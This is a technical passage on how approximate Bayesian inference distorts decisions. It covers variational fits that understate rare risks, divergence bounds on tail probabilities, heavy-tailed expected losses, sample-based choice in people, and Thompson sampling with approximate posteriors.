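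The same fit overstates other risks. One is the risk that the first load exceeds the second by more than 3. The difference between the loads has an exact variance of 1, but its variance under q is 1.5. The exact probability of the event is 0.00135, while its probability under q is 0.0072, or 5.3 times the exact value. An agent may then pay for a needless precaution but, as before, it loses at most the cost of that precaution.

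Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, prove that a factorized fit to correlated Gaussian unknowns must overstate the variance in some direction. For the beam, the fit halves the variance of the sum and multiplies that of the difference by 1.5. These two ratios average exactly 1, as the ratios along the principal axes of p do in every case they cover. In linear regression with a prior that treats all directions alike, the fit on average overstates the uncertainty of predictions for inputs like the training data and understates it for inputs equally likely to come from any direction. A regression model of this kind is therefore more likely to understate a risk in unfamiliar conditions than in familiar ones.

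### Other factorized fits to the same loads

Changing the divergence changes the factorized fit, but none of the usual divergences gives the right probability of failure. In *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024) prove that if the exact posterior has correlations, a factorized approximation can match at most one of three measures of its uncertainty: the variances, the precisions (the diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix), or the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures overall spread.

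For Gaussians, minimizing KL(q‖p) matches the precisions and minimizing KL(p‖q) matches the variances. Minimizing one of the Rényi divergences, which lie between these two, matches the determinant.

| What the fit matches | Variance of each load | Probability of failure | Times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precisions, lowest KL(q‖p) | 0.75 | 0.000011 | 122 |
| Determinant | 0.87 | 0.000039 | 34 |
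| Variances, lowest KL(p‖q) | 1 | 0.00012 | 11 |
| Exact posterior | 1 | 0.00135 | |

Only the fit with the lowest KL(p‖q) puts the probability of failure above the threshold of 0.0001, but only narrowly. If the loss were 5,000 instead of 10,000, the threshold would be 0.0002, and an agent using this fit would also skip the precaution, with a regret of about 5.75. A factorized Gaussian with the right probability of failure would need to give each load a variance of 1.5, which is wrong for either load on its own.

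Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, show that a factorized fit both shrinks the variances of the unknowns and removes the correlations between them. Shrinking the variances reduces entropy, a measure of overall uncertainty, while removing the correlations increases it. For the sum of two positively correlated loads, however, both effects reduce the tail probability. Removing the correlation lowers the variance of the sum from 3 to 2, which makes the probability of failure 11 times too low. Shrinking the variances lowers the variance of the sum further, to 1.5, and reduces the probability of failure by another factor of 11.

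Margossian and colleagues also rank divergences by the variances they produce for Gaussians. A score-based divergence, which compares the slopes of log p and log q, can be more extreme than either KL divergence. The variances it produces can collapse to zero when it averages over q, or grow without limit when it averages over p.

### How much tail probability a small divergence allows

The beam is one example, but we can also calculate the worst case. Suppose q assigns probability ε = 10⁻⁶ to an event whose exact probability is π. The worst case depends only on π and ε, as with the information distances in the previous section.

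If KL(q‖p) is 0.01, the largest possible π satisfies

ε log(ε/π) + (1 − ε) log[(1 − ε)/(1 − π)] = 0.01

The first term is negligible because it is multiplied by ε, so −log(1 − π) ≈ 0.01. This gives π ≈ 1 − e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.00995, which is nearly ten thousand times the probability under q.

If KL(p‖q) is 0.01, the condition is

π log(π/ε) + (1 − π) log[(1 − π)/(1 − ε)] = 0.01

For small π the second term is about −π, so the condition becomes π[log(π/ε) − 1] ≈ 0.01, which gives π ≈ 0.0016. This divergence averages over p, so a large ratio π/ε raises it only through the logarithm.

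Chi-square divergence penalizes large ratios more heavily. It is the average over q of (p/q − 1)², and for a single event it equals

(π − ε)²/ε + (π − ε)²/(1 − ε) = (π − ε)²/[ε(1 − ε)]

Setting this to 0.01 gives π ≈ ε + 0.1√ε, or about 0.0001.

The next table gives the largest exact probability that each divergence allows when q gives the event a probability of one in a million.

| Divergence | Value 0.01 | Value 0.1 | Value 1 |
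|---|---|---|---|
| KL(q‖p) | 0.00995 | 0.095 | 0.63 |
| KL(p‖q) | 0.0016 | 0.012 | 0.095 |
| Chi-square | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |

The beam's precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10,000. If q gives the event a probability of 10⁻⁶, a divergence of 0.01 allows a regret of about 99 under KL(q‖p), 15 under KL(p‖q) and 0.01 under chi-square. If q gives the event a probability of 10⁻¹² instead, the highest probability that p can give it is still about 0.00995 under KL(q‖p). That limit falls only to 0.0005 under KL(p‖q), but to 10⁻⁷ under chi-square.

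A KL(q‖p) of 0.01 nats would be a very close fit by ordinary standards. Huggins and colleagues cite reported values from about 1 to nearly 500 nats. They also calculate that the best factorized Gaussian approximation to a correlated Gaussian has a divergence above 1 nat unless the dimension and the correlation are both fairly small. At 1 nat, an event with a probability of one in a million under q could have a probability of 63% under the exact posterior p.

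How close a real posterior comes to these limits depends on its shape. In the beam example, a divergence of 0.144 nats allows a failure probability of up to about 13%, but the exact probability is 0.135%. In the reactor example, the Gaussian q₁ has a KL(q‖p) of 0.105 nats, which allows a meltdown probability of up to 10%, and the exact probability is 9.8%. This is close to the limit because the probability that q₁ misses is in a separate peak.

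Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, derive bounds that apply to every event of a given rarity. In the notation used here, let M_α be the average of (p/q)^α over q, for some α greater than 1. The Rényi divergence of order α is a rescaled logarithm of M_α. For any event A,

p(A) ≤ M_α^(1/α) × q(A)^(1 − 1/α)

A higher α ties the exact probability more closely to the approximate one. At α = 2 the bound is proportional to the square root of q(A), and as α grows it approaches q(A) times the largest value of p/q. The bound can be loose. M₂ is 1 plus the chi-square divergence, so when that divergence is 0.01 and q(A) is 10⁻⁶, the upper bound is 0.001, ten times the worst case calculated above.

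For a thin-tailed q, M_α may be infinite. In the beam example, the sum s has variance 3 under p and 1.5 under q, so p² and q both fall in proportion to e^(−s²/3). The ratio p²/q is therefore constant in s, and its integral, M₂, is infinite. The chi-square divergence is infinite too, although KL(q‖p) is only 0.144. Values of α below 2 still give a bound, and the tightest, at α ≈ 1.93, limits the probability of failure to at most 0.0069. This is five times the exact figure but still enough to show that the agent cannot safely skip the precaution.

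Dupuis and colleagues also note that the method gives no information when KL(p‖q) is greater than log[1/q(A)], because the upper bound is then 1. For an event with a probability of 10⁻⁶ under q, this threshold is 13.8 nats. An agent would also need to know M_α, which depends on p. M_α is difficult to estimate using draws from q because the largest ratios are in regions where those draws rarely fall.

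### Small divergences with arbitrarily large errors

Rare events can also distort averages. Huggins and colleagues prove that KL(q‖p) can stay below a fixed value while the error in the mean or variance grows without limit. Their examples use distributions with a single peak, so the error does not come from q missing one of p's peaks.

Two of the examples use the Weibull distribution, a common model for lifetimes. A smaller shape parameter gives it a heavier upper tail. Suppose q has shape k and p has shape k/2, both with scale 1. KL(q‖p) is 0.29 nats for every k, but the means of q and p move far apart as k falls.

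| Shape k of q | Mean under q | Exact mean | Error in standard deviations of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 24 | 4.9 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 40,320 | 202 |

If the unknown is a financial loss and k is 0.25, an agent using q would refuse to pay 100 for insurance against an expected loss of 40,320.

The KL divergence is the same in every row because it does not depend on the scale used to describe the unknown. Raising every value to the power k/2 turns each pair in the table into the same two distributions, with shapes 2 and 1. The rows therefore differ only in how far they stretch the scale, which changes the mean but not the probabilities that KL divergence compares.

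Exchanging p and q gives a KL(q‖p) of 0.88 nats. The mean under q is now too high, by an unbounded number of standard deviations of p. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is also small here, at less than 0.4, so a low value does not guarantee an accurate mean or variance. A low value does limit how far q can understate the probability of an event, but q can still put too much probability on very large values.

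The other example takes q to be a standard Gaussian and p a Student-t distribution with slightly more than 2 degrees of freedom. KL(q‖p) is below 0.12 nats, but the variance of p grows without limit as the degrees of freedom approach 2. At exactly 2 degrees of freedom, a value above 5 has a probability of 1.9% under p and about 0.00003% under q. The Gaussian closest to p has an even lower KL(q‖p), and its variance is also finite.

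Even a divergence below 0.12 or 0.88 nats, values that a practitioner might not consider small for a single unknown, gives no protection if the loss is large enough. In Kadane and Chuang's example, leaving out the one-in-a-thousand chance produces a divergence of only 0.001 nats, whatever the size of the omitted value. Huggins and colleagues propose checking fits with error bounds that account for the scale of the unknown.

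### When the exact expected loss is infinite

When the loss is unbounded, the expected loss can be finite under a thin-tailed approximation q but infinite under the exact posterior p. Suppose the loss is e^X, and X is a standard Gaussian under q but a Student-t under p. The expected loss under q is e^(1/2), about 1.65. Under p it is infinite for any number of degrees of freedom, because the density falls only as a power of X while the loss grows exponentially.

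This can happen even when the two distributions are almost identical. With 30 degrees of freedom, KL(q‖p) is less than 0.002 nats. The product of the loss and the density falls as X rises from 1 to 30, then grows without limit. At X = 30 the loss is about 10¹³, so the infinite expectation comes entirely from losses larger than that. Capping the loss makes the expectation finite, which changes the comparison.

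| Largest possible loss | Gaussian q | Student-t, 30 degrees of freedom | Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22,000 | 1.65 | 1.73 | 6.4 |
| 485 million | 1.65 | 1.73 | about 1,900 |
| No limit | 1.65 | infinite | infinite |

With 30 degrees of freedom, any plausible cap makes the Gaussian a good approximation for this purpose, but with 5 degrees of freedom, the expected loss depends mainly on where the cap is.

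Economists encountered this problem in models of risk. *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (Geweke, 2001) showed that, for the power utility functions economists commonly use, small changes in the distribution or in prior information can determine whether expected utility exists. With these functions, aversion to proportional risks is the same at every level of wealth.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, applied a similar argument to climate policy. The paper asks how much consumption society would give up now for one certain extra unit in about two centuries. Let Y be the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, and let γ measure aversion to risk. The answer is proportional to the expected value of e^(−γY). If Y is Gaussian with known mean μ and standard deviation s, that expectation is

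e^(−γμ + γ²s²/2)

which is finite. In practice nobody knows s and has to infer it from data. With a standard prior, averaging over the remaining uncertainty about s turns the Gaussian into a Student-t, and the expectation becomes infinite. More data make the two curves more alike but never make the expectation finite. A forecaster who plugs in an estimate of s and treats it as exact is therefore using a thin-tailed approximation.

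Weitzman makes the expectation finite by assuming that consumption cannot fall below a minimum, which depends on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If that value is 100 times annual consumption per person, the minimum is about 1% of present consumption when γ is 2. If it is 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1%, and an extra unit of consumption in the worst case is worth about a hundred times as much as it is with the 1% minimum. By Weitzman's "dismal theorem", the expectation grows without limit as the value society places on avoiding its destruction rises. For any fixed minimum, enough data bring the expectation close to its true value, but no fixed amount of data is enough for every possible minimum.

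Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replies that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and does not apply to many kinds of uncertainty, but agrees that the choice of distribution matters. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2013), in *Economics meets statistics*, attribute the problem to the utility function. They argue that a power function may describe preferences well at ordinary levels of consumption but badly near zero. Expected utility is finite for every distribution only if utility is bounded, and no society would give up everything it has to reduce one risk. They replace the power function with others that keep the expectation finite under heavy tails, and find that the resulting climate policies change little under reasonable changes to the inputs.

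Weitzman anticipates part of this reply. Limiting utility or cutting off the tail removes the infinity, but the result may still depend heavily on a limit that nobody knows how to set. The table above supports both sides, since the cap hardly matters with 30 degrees of freedom but largely determines the result with 5.

If doing nothing has an infinite expected loss under the exact posterior p and a precaution has a finite one, the precaution is the better choice, and an agent that skips it because of a Gaussian approximation q has infinite regret. If every available action has an infinite expected loss under p, expected loss cannot rank the actions and regret is undefined. A Gaussian q can still give every action a finite expected loss, with one action clearly the lowest, so the agent may never discover that its loss function and exact posterior do not determine a choice.

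## Deciding from a few samples, in machines and people

Many computer programs, and perhaps people, represent a belief as a set of samples instead of a fitted formula. Samples from the exact posterior p do not systematically underrepresent its tails, but a finite set may contain no example of a rare event.

### Rare events that no sample contains

In the two-load example, the beam fails with probability 0.00135. The chance that k independent samples include no failure is (1 − 0.00135)ᵏ, which is 87% for 100 samples and 26% for 1,000. If its samples include no failure, an agent that uses the fraction of failures as the probability of failure will act as if the beam could not fail. It skips the precaution, which costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 10,000, so its regret is 12.5. The average regret over many sets of samples is 10.9 with 100 samples and 3.2 with 1,000.

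When the samples do include a failure, the estimate can be far too high. If one sample in 100 is a failure, the agent estimates the probability at 1%, more than seven times the exact figure. The error does no harm if the precaution costs 1, because the agent should take it anyway. If the precaution costs 50, the threshold is 0.5% and the agent should skip it. With 100 samples, the agent wrongly takes it about 13% of the time, with a regret of 36.5 each time.

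The fraction of failures is correct on average across many sets of samples, because the overestimates balance the zeros, but this is little help to an agent with only one set. Seeing no failures in 100 samples is also weak evidence that failure is impossible, since this would happen 37% of the time if the probability of failure were 1%.

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) cites textbook advice that 100 samples are often enough for reasonable inference, but 2,500 or more may be needed to avoid discounting rare events. Even 2,500 samples would miss the beam's failure 3.4% of the time. These figures assume independent samples. Successive samples from a Markov chain resemble each other, so 1,000 of them may be no more informative than a far smaller number of independent ones.

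### When one sample is enough

People often choose as if they had drawn very few samples. Suppose a red light comes on in 70% of trials and a green light in the rest. Always betting on red wins 70% of the time, but many people bet on red in only about 70% of trials, which wins 58% of the time. Psychologists call this probability matching, and other animals do it too. An agent that draws one sample for each bet and acts on it would do the same.

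Vul and colleagues argue that this can be a sensible policy because samples take time. In their basic model, an agent chooses between two actions, exactly one of which is right, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Let π be the posterior probability that the better action is right, so π is at least one half. An agent that knows π always takes the better action and is right with probability π. The sampling agent draws k possible states of the world and takes the action that is right in most of them. If m is the probability that the majority favours the better action, the agent is right with probability

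mπ + (1 − m)(1 − π)

With one sample, m equals π, and the agent's accuracy falls short of the best possible by (2π − 1)(1 − π). This is zero when π is one half, because the actions are equally good, and zero when π is 1, because every sample gives the right answer. The largest shortfall is 12.5 percentage points, at π = 0.75. If all values of π are equally common, the agent's average accuracy for an odd number of samples is

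3/4 − 1/[4(k + 2)]

One sample therefore raises average accuracy from 50% to 67%, and an unlimited number would raise it only to 75%.

Sampling takes time, so an agent that draws more samples makes fewer decisions in the time available. The next table shows the average reward per unit of time when a correct choice earns 1, each action takes one unit of time, and each sample takes a tenth of a unit.

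| Samples per decision | Average accuracy | Reward if mistakes cost nothing | Reward if each mistake costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 71% | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 11 | 73% | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best when a mistake carries a loss of 1 and an action takes less time than about ten samples. They speculate that a ratio of action time to sample time near ten is realistic for laboratory tasks, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a possibility might take a few hundred milliseconds. An agent that can stop as soon as its samples clearly agree takes about the same number of samples. With up to 32 options, one sample is still best over a wide range of ratios, although the best number rises to as many as 75 when samples take little time compared with an action.

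If every decision becomes more important by the same factor, the best number of samples in this model stays the same, because the time spent on one decision could have gone to another equally important one. The number rises when a decision is important relative to the value of the agent's time. Let S be the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong choice, and c the value of the time one sample takes. The average cost of relying on k samples is then about

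S/[4(k + 2)] + ck

which is lowest near k = ½√(S/c) − 2. When S is 100 times c, the agent should draw about 3 samples, and when S is 10,000 times c, about 48.

Vul and colleagues looked for this pattern in 25 published studies of probability matching. They measured the stakes by how much a participant could gain by always choosing the likelier option, and inferred the number of samples from how often participants chose it. The correlation between the logarithms of the two measures was 0.61. This evidence is indirect because nobody observed any samples. Both measures also depend on the same reward probabilities, which could produce part of the correlation.

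The two mistakes are also equally bad in the model, so its threshold is one half. Vul and colleagues acknowledge that a few samples could lead an agent to play Russian roulette, because most samples would show an empty chamber. The beam is a more extreme case, because an agent that drew one sample would skip the precaution 99.9% of the time. Vul and colleagues suggest that such agents could sample high-stakes possibilities more often than their probabilities warrant.

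### Sampling where the stakes are high

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, develop this suggestion into a method called utility-weighted sampling. Let d(θ) be the difference in utility between two actions when the truth is θ. The agent draws its samples from the distribution

g(θ) ∝ p(θ) |d(θ)|

The agent samples each possibility θ in proportion to its probability, p(θ), multiplied by how much the choice matters if θ is true, |d(θ)|, where d(θ) is the difference in utility between the two actions. To correct for the distortion in this sampling distribution, g(θ), the agent gives each sample an importance weight, p(θ)/g(θ), and takes a weighted average of d. The weights are proportional to 1/|d(θ)|, so they cancel the size of d(θ) and leave only its sign. The agent can therefore choose by counting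 which action does better in more of the samples.

The vote gives the right answer in the long run. An action's expected advantage is how much better it does than the other action, averaged over all cases and counted as zero where it does worse. The chance that a sample favours an action is its expected advantage divided by the sum of both actions' expected advantages, which is above one half whenever the action has the higher expected utility.

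For the beam, 93% of utility-weighted samples contain a failure, compared with 0.135% of ordinary ones. An agent that draws a single utility-weighted sample therefore takes the precaution 93% of the time, and its average regret falls from 12.5 to 0.9. With three samples it takes the precaution 99% of the time. However, it estimates the benefit very poorly. After a single sample that contains a failure, it puts the precaution's net benefit at 9,999, when the exact figure is 12.5.

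Lieder and colleagues accept this bias because it greatly reduces variance. The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. As the number of samples n grows, the squared bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n² and the variance only in proportion to 1/n, so they choose the sampling distribution mainly to reduce variance. The best distribution for reducing variance depends on how far d(θ) is from its average, but the agent does not know that average. They replace it with zero or with the average outcome of similar past decisions.

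In one version of Russian roulette, surviving has a utility of 1 and dying has a utility of minus one billion. To refuse the game at least 99.99% of the time, an agent needs 51 ordinary samples but only one utility-weighted sample. With that one weighted sample, the agent overestimates the expected loss by a factor of six. An agent needs almost 700,000 ordinary samples to have an even chance of considering a one-in-a-million disaster even once.

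An agent can sample this way only if it can find the extreme outcomes. Lieder and colleagues propose that people find them through memory. In their model, an experience leaves a stronger memory trace the more it differed from what the person expected, and stronger traces come to mind more often. A disaster that the person has never experienced or heard of leaves no trace, so the method does not help with it.

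One experiment tested the model by asking 78 people to estimate how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in a year. The more extreme an event was, the more people tended to overestimate its frequency (rank correlation 0.46), and they overestimated the frequency of murder by a factor of more than 150. The extreme events also tended to be rare, so the experiment could not show whether extremity or rarity explained the overestimation. Earlier experiments by Madan, Ludvig and Spetch separated the two by making extreme and moderate outcomes equally frequent. People still overestimated the extreme ones, although by less than the basic model predicts.

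Lieder and colleagues also fitted the model to choices between gambles. It reproduces the tendency of the same people to buy both lottery tickets and insurance, because in the model jackpots and disasters both come to mind too often. The model was also used to predict how often people chose the riskier of two described gambles, on data from a public prediction contest. It did better than the standard version of prospect theory, a leading account of risky choice, but not as well as the best models. The best-fitting number of samples ranged from 1 to 10 across the datasets, so the fits do not show that people draw any particular number.

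Extra attention to extreme outcomes only partly protects people from the errors of small samples. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports that people who learn the odds from experience give too little weight to rare outcomes and too much to extreme ones. The two effects add together, but the effect of rarity is larger, so people in the experiment still underweighted an outcome that was both rare and extreme, though less than one that was only rare.

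### Errors of inference in people and animals

People often choose differently when they see the same evidence again. Many researchers have attributed this to noise in the senses or in carrying out a response. *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (Beck, Ma and colleagues, 2012) argues that in complex tasks the main cause is more likely faulty inference, because the brain has to approximate calculations it cannot do exactly.

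They illustrate the argument with a politician who receives two weekly polls, one of 900 people and one of 100. The best estimate gives the polls weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If true support is constant at 60%, this estimate varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the politician wrongly assumes the polls are the same size and takes a simple average, the standard deviation is 2.6 points. Taking a simple average adds no randomness of its own, but it amplifies the noise in the data by giving too much weight to the less reliable poll.

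Beck and colleagues apply the same reasoning to animals. An earlier study of monkeys following a moving target with their eyes traced 92% of the variation in their eye movements to errors in estimating the target's speed, direction and timing. Beck and colleagues suggest that the visual system processes moving dots poorly because it is adapted to natural scenes. If so, the errors should shrink when the target suits the visual system better, even if it carries no more information. They supported their case with simulations but did not test this prediction.

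Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, designed a task to separate the possible causes. Participants saw a sequence of 2 to 16 striped patterns, called cards, at about three per second, and had to say which of two or three decks the sequence came from. The tilt of the stripes varied between cards, and each deck favoured a particular tilt. The analysis covered 57 people in three experiments.

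Noise in the response is the same however many cards a person sees, whereas noise in the senses or in the inference builds up with every card. The variability of participants' choices grew with the number of cards, which ruled out the response as the main source. Sensory noise alone could explain the variability only if participants misjudged tilts by about 20 degrees, but a separate test showed that they could distinguish tilts of about 2.4 degrees. When Drugowitsch and colleagues fitted all three sources of noise together for the two-deck task, inference accounted for 89% of the variability in one experiment and 96% in another.

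In the third experiment, participants unknowingly saw the same sequences more than once. A fixed bias would produce the same mistake each time, but a noisy calculation might not. Biases accounted for about a third of the departure from optimal choice, and random variation for about two thirds. Drugowitsch and colleagues agree with Beck and colleagues that inference is the main problem, but find that most of the error is noise. Their method cannot fully separate the two explanations, because a fixed but faulty calculation that amplifies a little sensory noise would also make choices look random. A later study by the Drugowitsch Lab (2020) and other researchers examined how wrong assumptions can make behaviour variable without noisy neurons.

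*Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work that extended the result to visual search. Errors of inference were about as large as before when people could look for as long as they liked, but sensory noise contributed more when time was short. Choices between gambles also suggest errors of inference, because people can read the odds and prizes without difficulty but still choose inconsistently. When two gambles have similar expected values, people reverse their choice about 25% of the time when they see the pair again. When one gamble is at least as good as the other for every level of prize, people were inconsistent only about 2% of the time in one study and 5% in another. Random slips in pressing a button can't explain this difference, because they would affect both kinds of choice equally.

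Sanborn and colleagues attribute much of this noise to the brain's use of samples, but noisy inference can have other causes. Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, compared many models of people's responses and rejected both probability matching and the averaging of samples. The best-fitting models had noisy estimates of the prior and a noisy posterior. *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* (2021) derives both bias and variability from a trade-off between accurate inference and the mental effort it takes.

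People may also fail to allow for this noise. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) ran six experiments in which people judged the average tilt of a group of patterns. They argue that people allow for noise in their senses but not for the noise they add when combining several pieces of information. Someone who ignores this added noise would treat a rough probability estimate as exact, like the agent that finds no failures in 100 samples and concludes that the beam cannot fail.

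## Repeated decisions, where errors shape what the agent learns

In a series of decisions, each action can determine what evidence the agent sees next. An agent that wrongly believes an option is poor may avoid it and so never see the evidence that would correct the belief.

### Bandit problems and Thompson sampling

The simplest model of this feedback is the bandit problem. At each step an agent chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward. Each arm has a fixed average reward that the agent doesn't know, and the agent sees only the reward of the arm it chose. For example, a shop that can charge a high or a low price faces a bandit problem because it sees only how customers respond to the price it charges.

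An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected immediate reward can settle on the wrong arm too early, even with an exact posterior. The best plan over all future steps is usually too hard to compute, so a popular shortcut is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. At each step the agent draws one hypothesis from its posterior (here, one possible average reward for every arm) and chooses the arm that is best under that hypothesis. An arm with a 13% probability of being the best therefore has a 13% chance of being chosen. This is the probability matching described in the previous section, but here choosing an arm that seems worse is useful because it produces evidence.

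Researchers judge such methods by cumulative regret, the total expected reward lost compared with always choosing the arm that is truly best. This differs from the regret in earlier sections, which compares an approximation with the exact posterior. Even an agent with the exact posterior has some cumulative regret, because it has to learn which arm is best. If cumulative regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of steps T, the average loss per step shrinks to zero. The average loss stays above zero if regret is linear, growing in proportion to T. Under standard conditions, the cumulative regret of exact Thompson sampling grows roughly with √T, so 100 times as many steps produce about ten times the loss.

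Feedback can magnify even a one-time error. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, consider an agent that starts with the wrong prior. If the total variation distance between that prior and the right one is ε, the agent's expected reward over H steps differs by at most about H²ε from what it would have earned with the right prior. The bound grows with the square of H because one changed action can alter all the evidence and rewards that follow. For rewards between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.001, the bound is 1% of the largest possible total reward over 10 steps and 10% over 100 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

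### Beliefs that confirm themselves

A wrong model can also trap an agent whose inference is exact. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) study Thompson sampling when none of the agent's hypotheses is correct. Suppose the shop considers two models of its daily revenue.

| | Average revenue at the high price | Average revenue at the low price | Better price |
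|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 5 | 6 | Low |
| Model A | 5 | 3 | High |
| Model B | 2 | 6 | Low |

Model A is accurate at the high price and model B at the low one. If early sales happen to favour A, the shop mostly charges the high price, and sales at that price support A further. The probability of A approaches 1, and the shop loses 1 a day from then on. With different early sales, it would have settled on B and lost almost nothing.

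Now suppose A predicts 8 at the high price and 6 at the low one, while B predicts 5 and 9. Each model now predicts too high a figure for the price it ranks first, so charging that price produces evidence against the model. The shop switches between the two prices indefinitely, and its cumulative regret again grows linearly. Dai and colleagues prove that, when the two models rank different actions first, the agent is certain to settle on one particular model only if that model fits the evidence better under both actions.

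### Too much exploration and too little

Approximate inference can cause similar problems even when the model is right. In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) ask whether cumulative regret stays sublinear if the agent always samples from an approximation q whose divergence from the exact posterior p is within a fixed bound. They derive a new q from the exact posterior at every step, so an error can affect later beliefs only by changing the agent's actions.

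Their first example has two arms with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and the rewards from each arm have a standard deviation of 0.2. The prior is misleading, with a mean of 0.1 for arm 1 and 0.9 for arm 2, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. One approximation multiplies the standard deviations of the exact posterior by 4.5, and the other by 0.3. These figures determine the chance of choosing arm 1, the better arm.

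| Sampling distribution | Divergence | At the first step | When arm 2's average is known and arm 1 is untried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0 | 13% | 21% |
| Too wide | KL(p‖q) = 2 | 40% | 43% |
| Too narrow | KL(q‖p) = 1.5 | 0.008% | 0.4% |

In 1,000 simulations of 100 steps, both approximations led to more cumulative regret than exact sampling. The agent with the wide q gathered enough evidence to tell that arm 1 was better, but still chose arm 2 too often. The agent with the narrow q mostly chose arm 2 and did not find out which arm was better. It had about a 70% chance of never trying arm 1 in 100 steps.

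Both problems are temporary in this example. Both approximations become narrower as p does, and neither reduces an arm's chance to zero, so both agents would eventually settle on arm 1. Phan and colleagues construct approximations that behave worse to show that regret can be linear.

### A small loss that never stops

Suppose arm 1 is better than arm 2 by an amount Δ. For their first theorem, Phan and colleagues divide the density of p by a number r, slightly above 1, wherever arm 1 is better. They scale up the density everywhere else so that the total is still 1. The resulting q satisfies

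KL(p‖q) ≤ log r

To keep the divergence within ε nats, set r to e^ε. The agent then chooses arm 1 with probability at most e^(−ε), so its expected loss at each step is at least

Δ(1 − e^(−ε)) ≈ Δε

With a gap of 0.1 and a divergence of 0.01, the agent chooses the wrong arm at least 1% of the time and loses about 0.001 per step. That adds up to 1 after a thousand steps and 1,000 after a million. Because the loss per step never shrinks, cumulative regret grows linearly, even if the agent uses q for only a tenth of the steps.

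More evidence does not help, because even when the exact posterior p puts almost all its probability on arm 1 being better, q still moves 1% of the probability to arm 2. Once the evidence is clear, an agent that takes the Bayes action under q would still choose arm 1, but an agent that uses Thompson sampling would take the wrong action 1% of the time.

### A good option the agent never tries

The second theorem describes a much larger loss. Suppose arm 2 is a standard fertilizer and arm 1 is the same fertilizer with an additive. The agent's beliefs about the standard yield and about the effect of the additive are independent, so using the standard fertilizer provides no evidence about the additive. Under the prior, the additive is harmful with 99% probability, but it actually helps.

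The approximation q removes every hypothesis under which the additive helps and rescales the rest. As with the missing regions in the section on tails, the divergence depends only on the probability removed:

KL(q‖p) = log(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats

An agent that samples from q always uses the standard fertilizer, so it learns nothing about the additive. The exact probability therefore stays at 99% and the divergence at 0.01 nats, while the agent loses the gap Δ at every step. If the gap is 0.1, it loses 100,000 over a million steps, compared with about 1,000 in the previous construction. An agent that samples from the exact posterior would try the additive about once in 100 steps, so it would lose about 10 on average before its first trial.

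The example depends on a prior that is confident and wrong. Under that prior the additive helps only 1% of the time, so the loss per step, averaged over the prior, is about 1% of the additive's typical benefit when it helps. The total average loss still grows linearly with the number of steps. Excluding arm 1 takes a larger error if the prior is less confident, and takes 0.69 nats if the prior gives each arm an even chance of being better.

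A limit on KL(p‖q) would rule out this approximation, because that divergence is infinite here, but it would not rule out the approximation in the first theorem. Phan and colleagues prove both theorems for a family of divergences that includes both directions of KL, and find that the divergences between those two directions allow both failures. These failures are worst cases, and Phan and colleagues stress that low regret is still possible with a constant error.

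### Forced exploration

An agent that explores too little can correct this by sometimes choosing an arm at random. In the third theorem of Phan and colleagues, the probability of a random choice falls towards zero, but slowly enough that the agent never stops trying any arm. A probability of 1/n at step n meets this condition and adds only about 14 random choices over a million steps.

Cumulative regret is then sublinear as long as KL(q‖p) stays below some constant, even a large one. The argument has two steps:

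1. The agent tries every arm infinitely often, so the exact posterior p becomes certain which arm is best.
2. If q kept giving a fixed probability to another arm, KL(q‖p) would grow without limit, because p gives that arm almost none. So q must also settle on the best arm.

The second step can be slow. By the calculation in the section on tails, with p and q exchanged, q can give the wrong arm a probability of 0.16% when p gives it only one in a million, even if KL(q‖p) is just 0.01 nats. The theorem guarantees that the average loss shrinks to zero but gives no rate.

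It also assumes either independent Gaussian beliefs about the arms, with known noise, or a prior that is never close to zero within a bounded box of possible averages. The prior in the fertilizer example meets neither condition, but the same reasoning suggests that forced trials of the additive would reveal its benefit.

Forced exploration does not help an agent that already explores too much. In the two-armed simulation, it lowered regret for the agent with the narrow q but not for the agent with the wide q. Phan and colleagues tested why by having agents learn from each other's choices. An agent that sampled from the exact posterior did as well as usual when it learned from the wide-q agent's choices, so the wide-q agent was gathering good evidence but choosing badly. The narrow-q agent did much better when it learned from the exact sampler's choices, so its main problem was the evidence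 it gathered.

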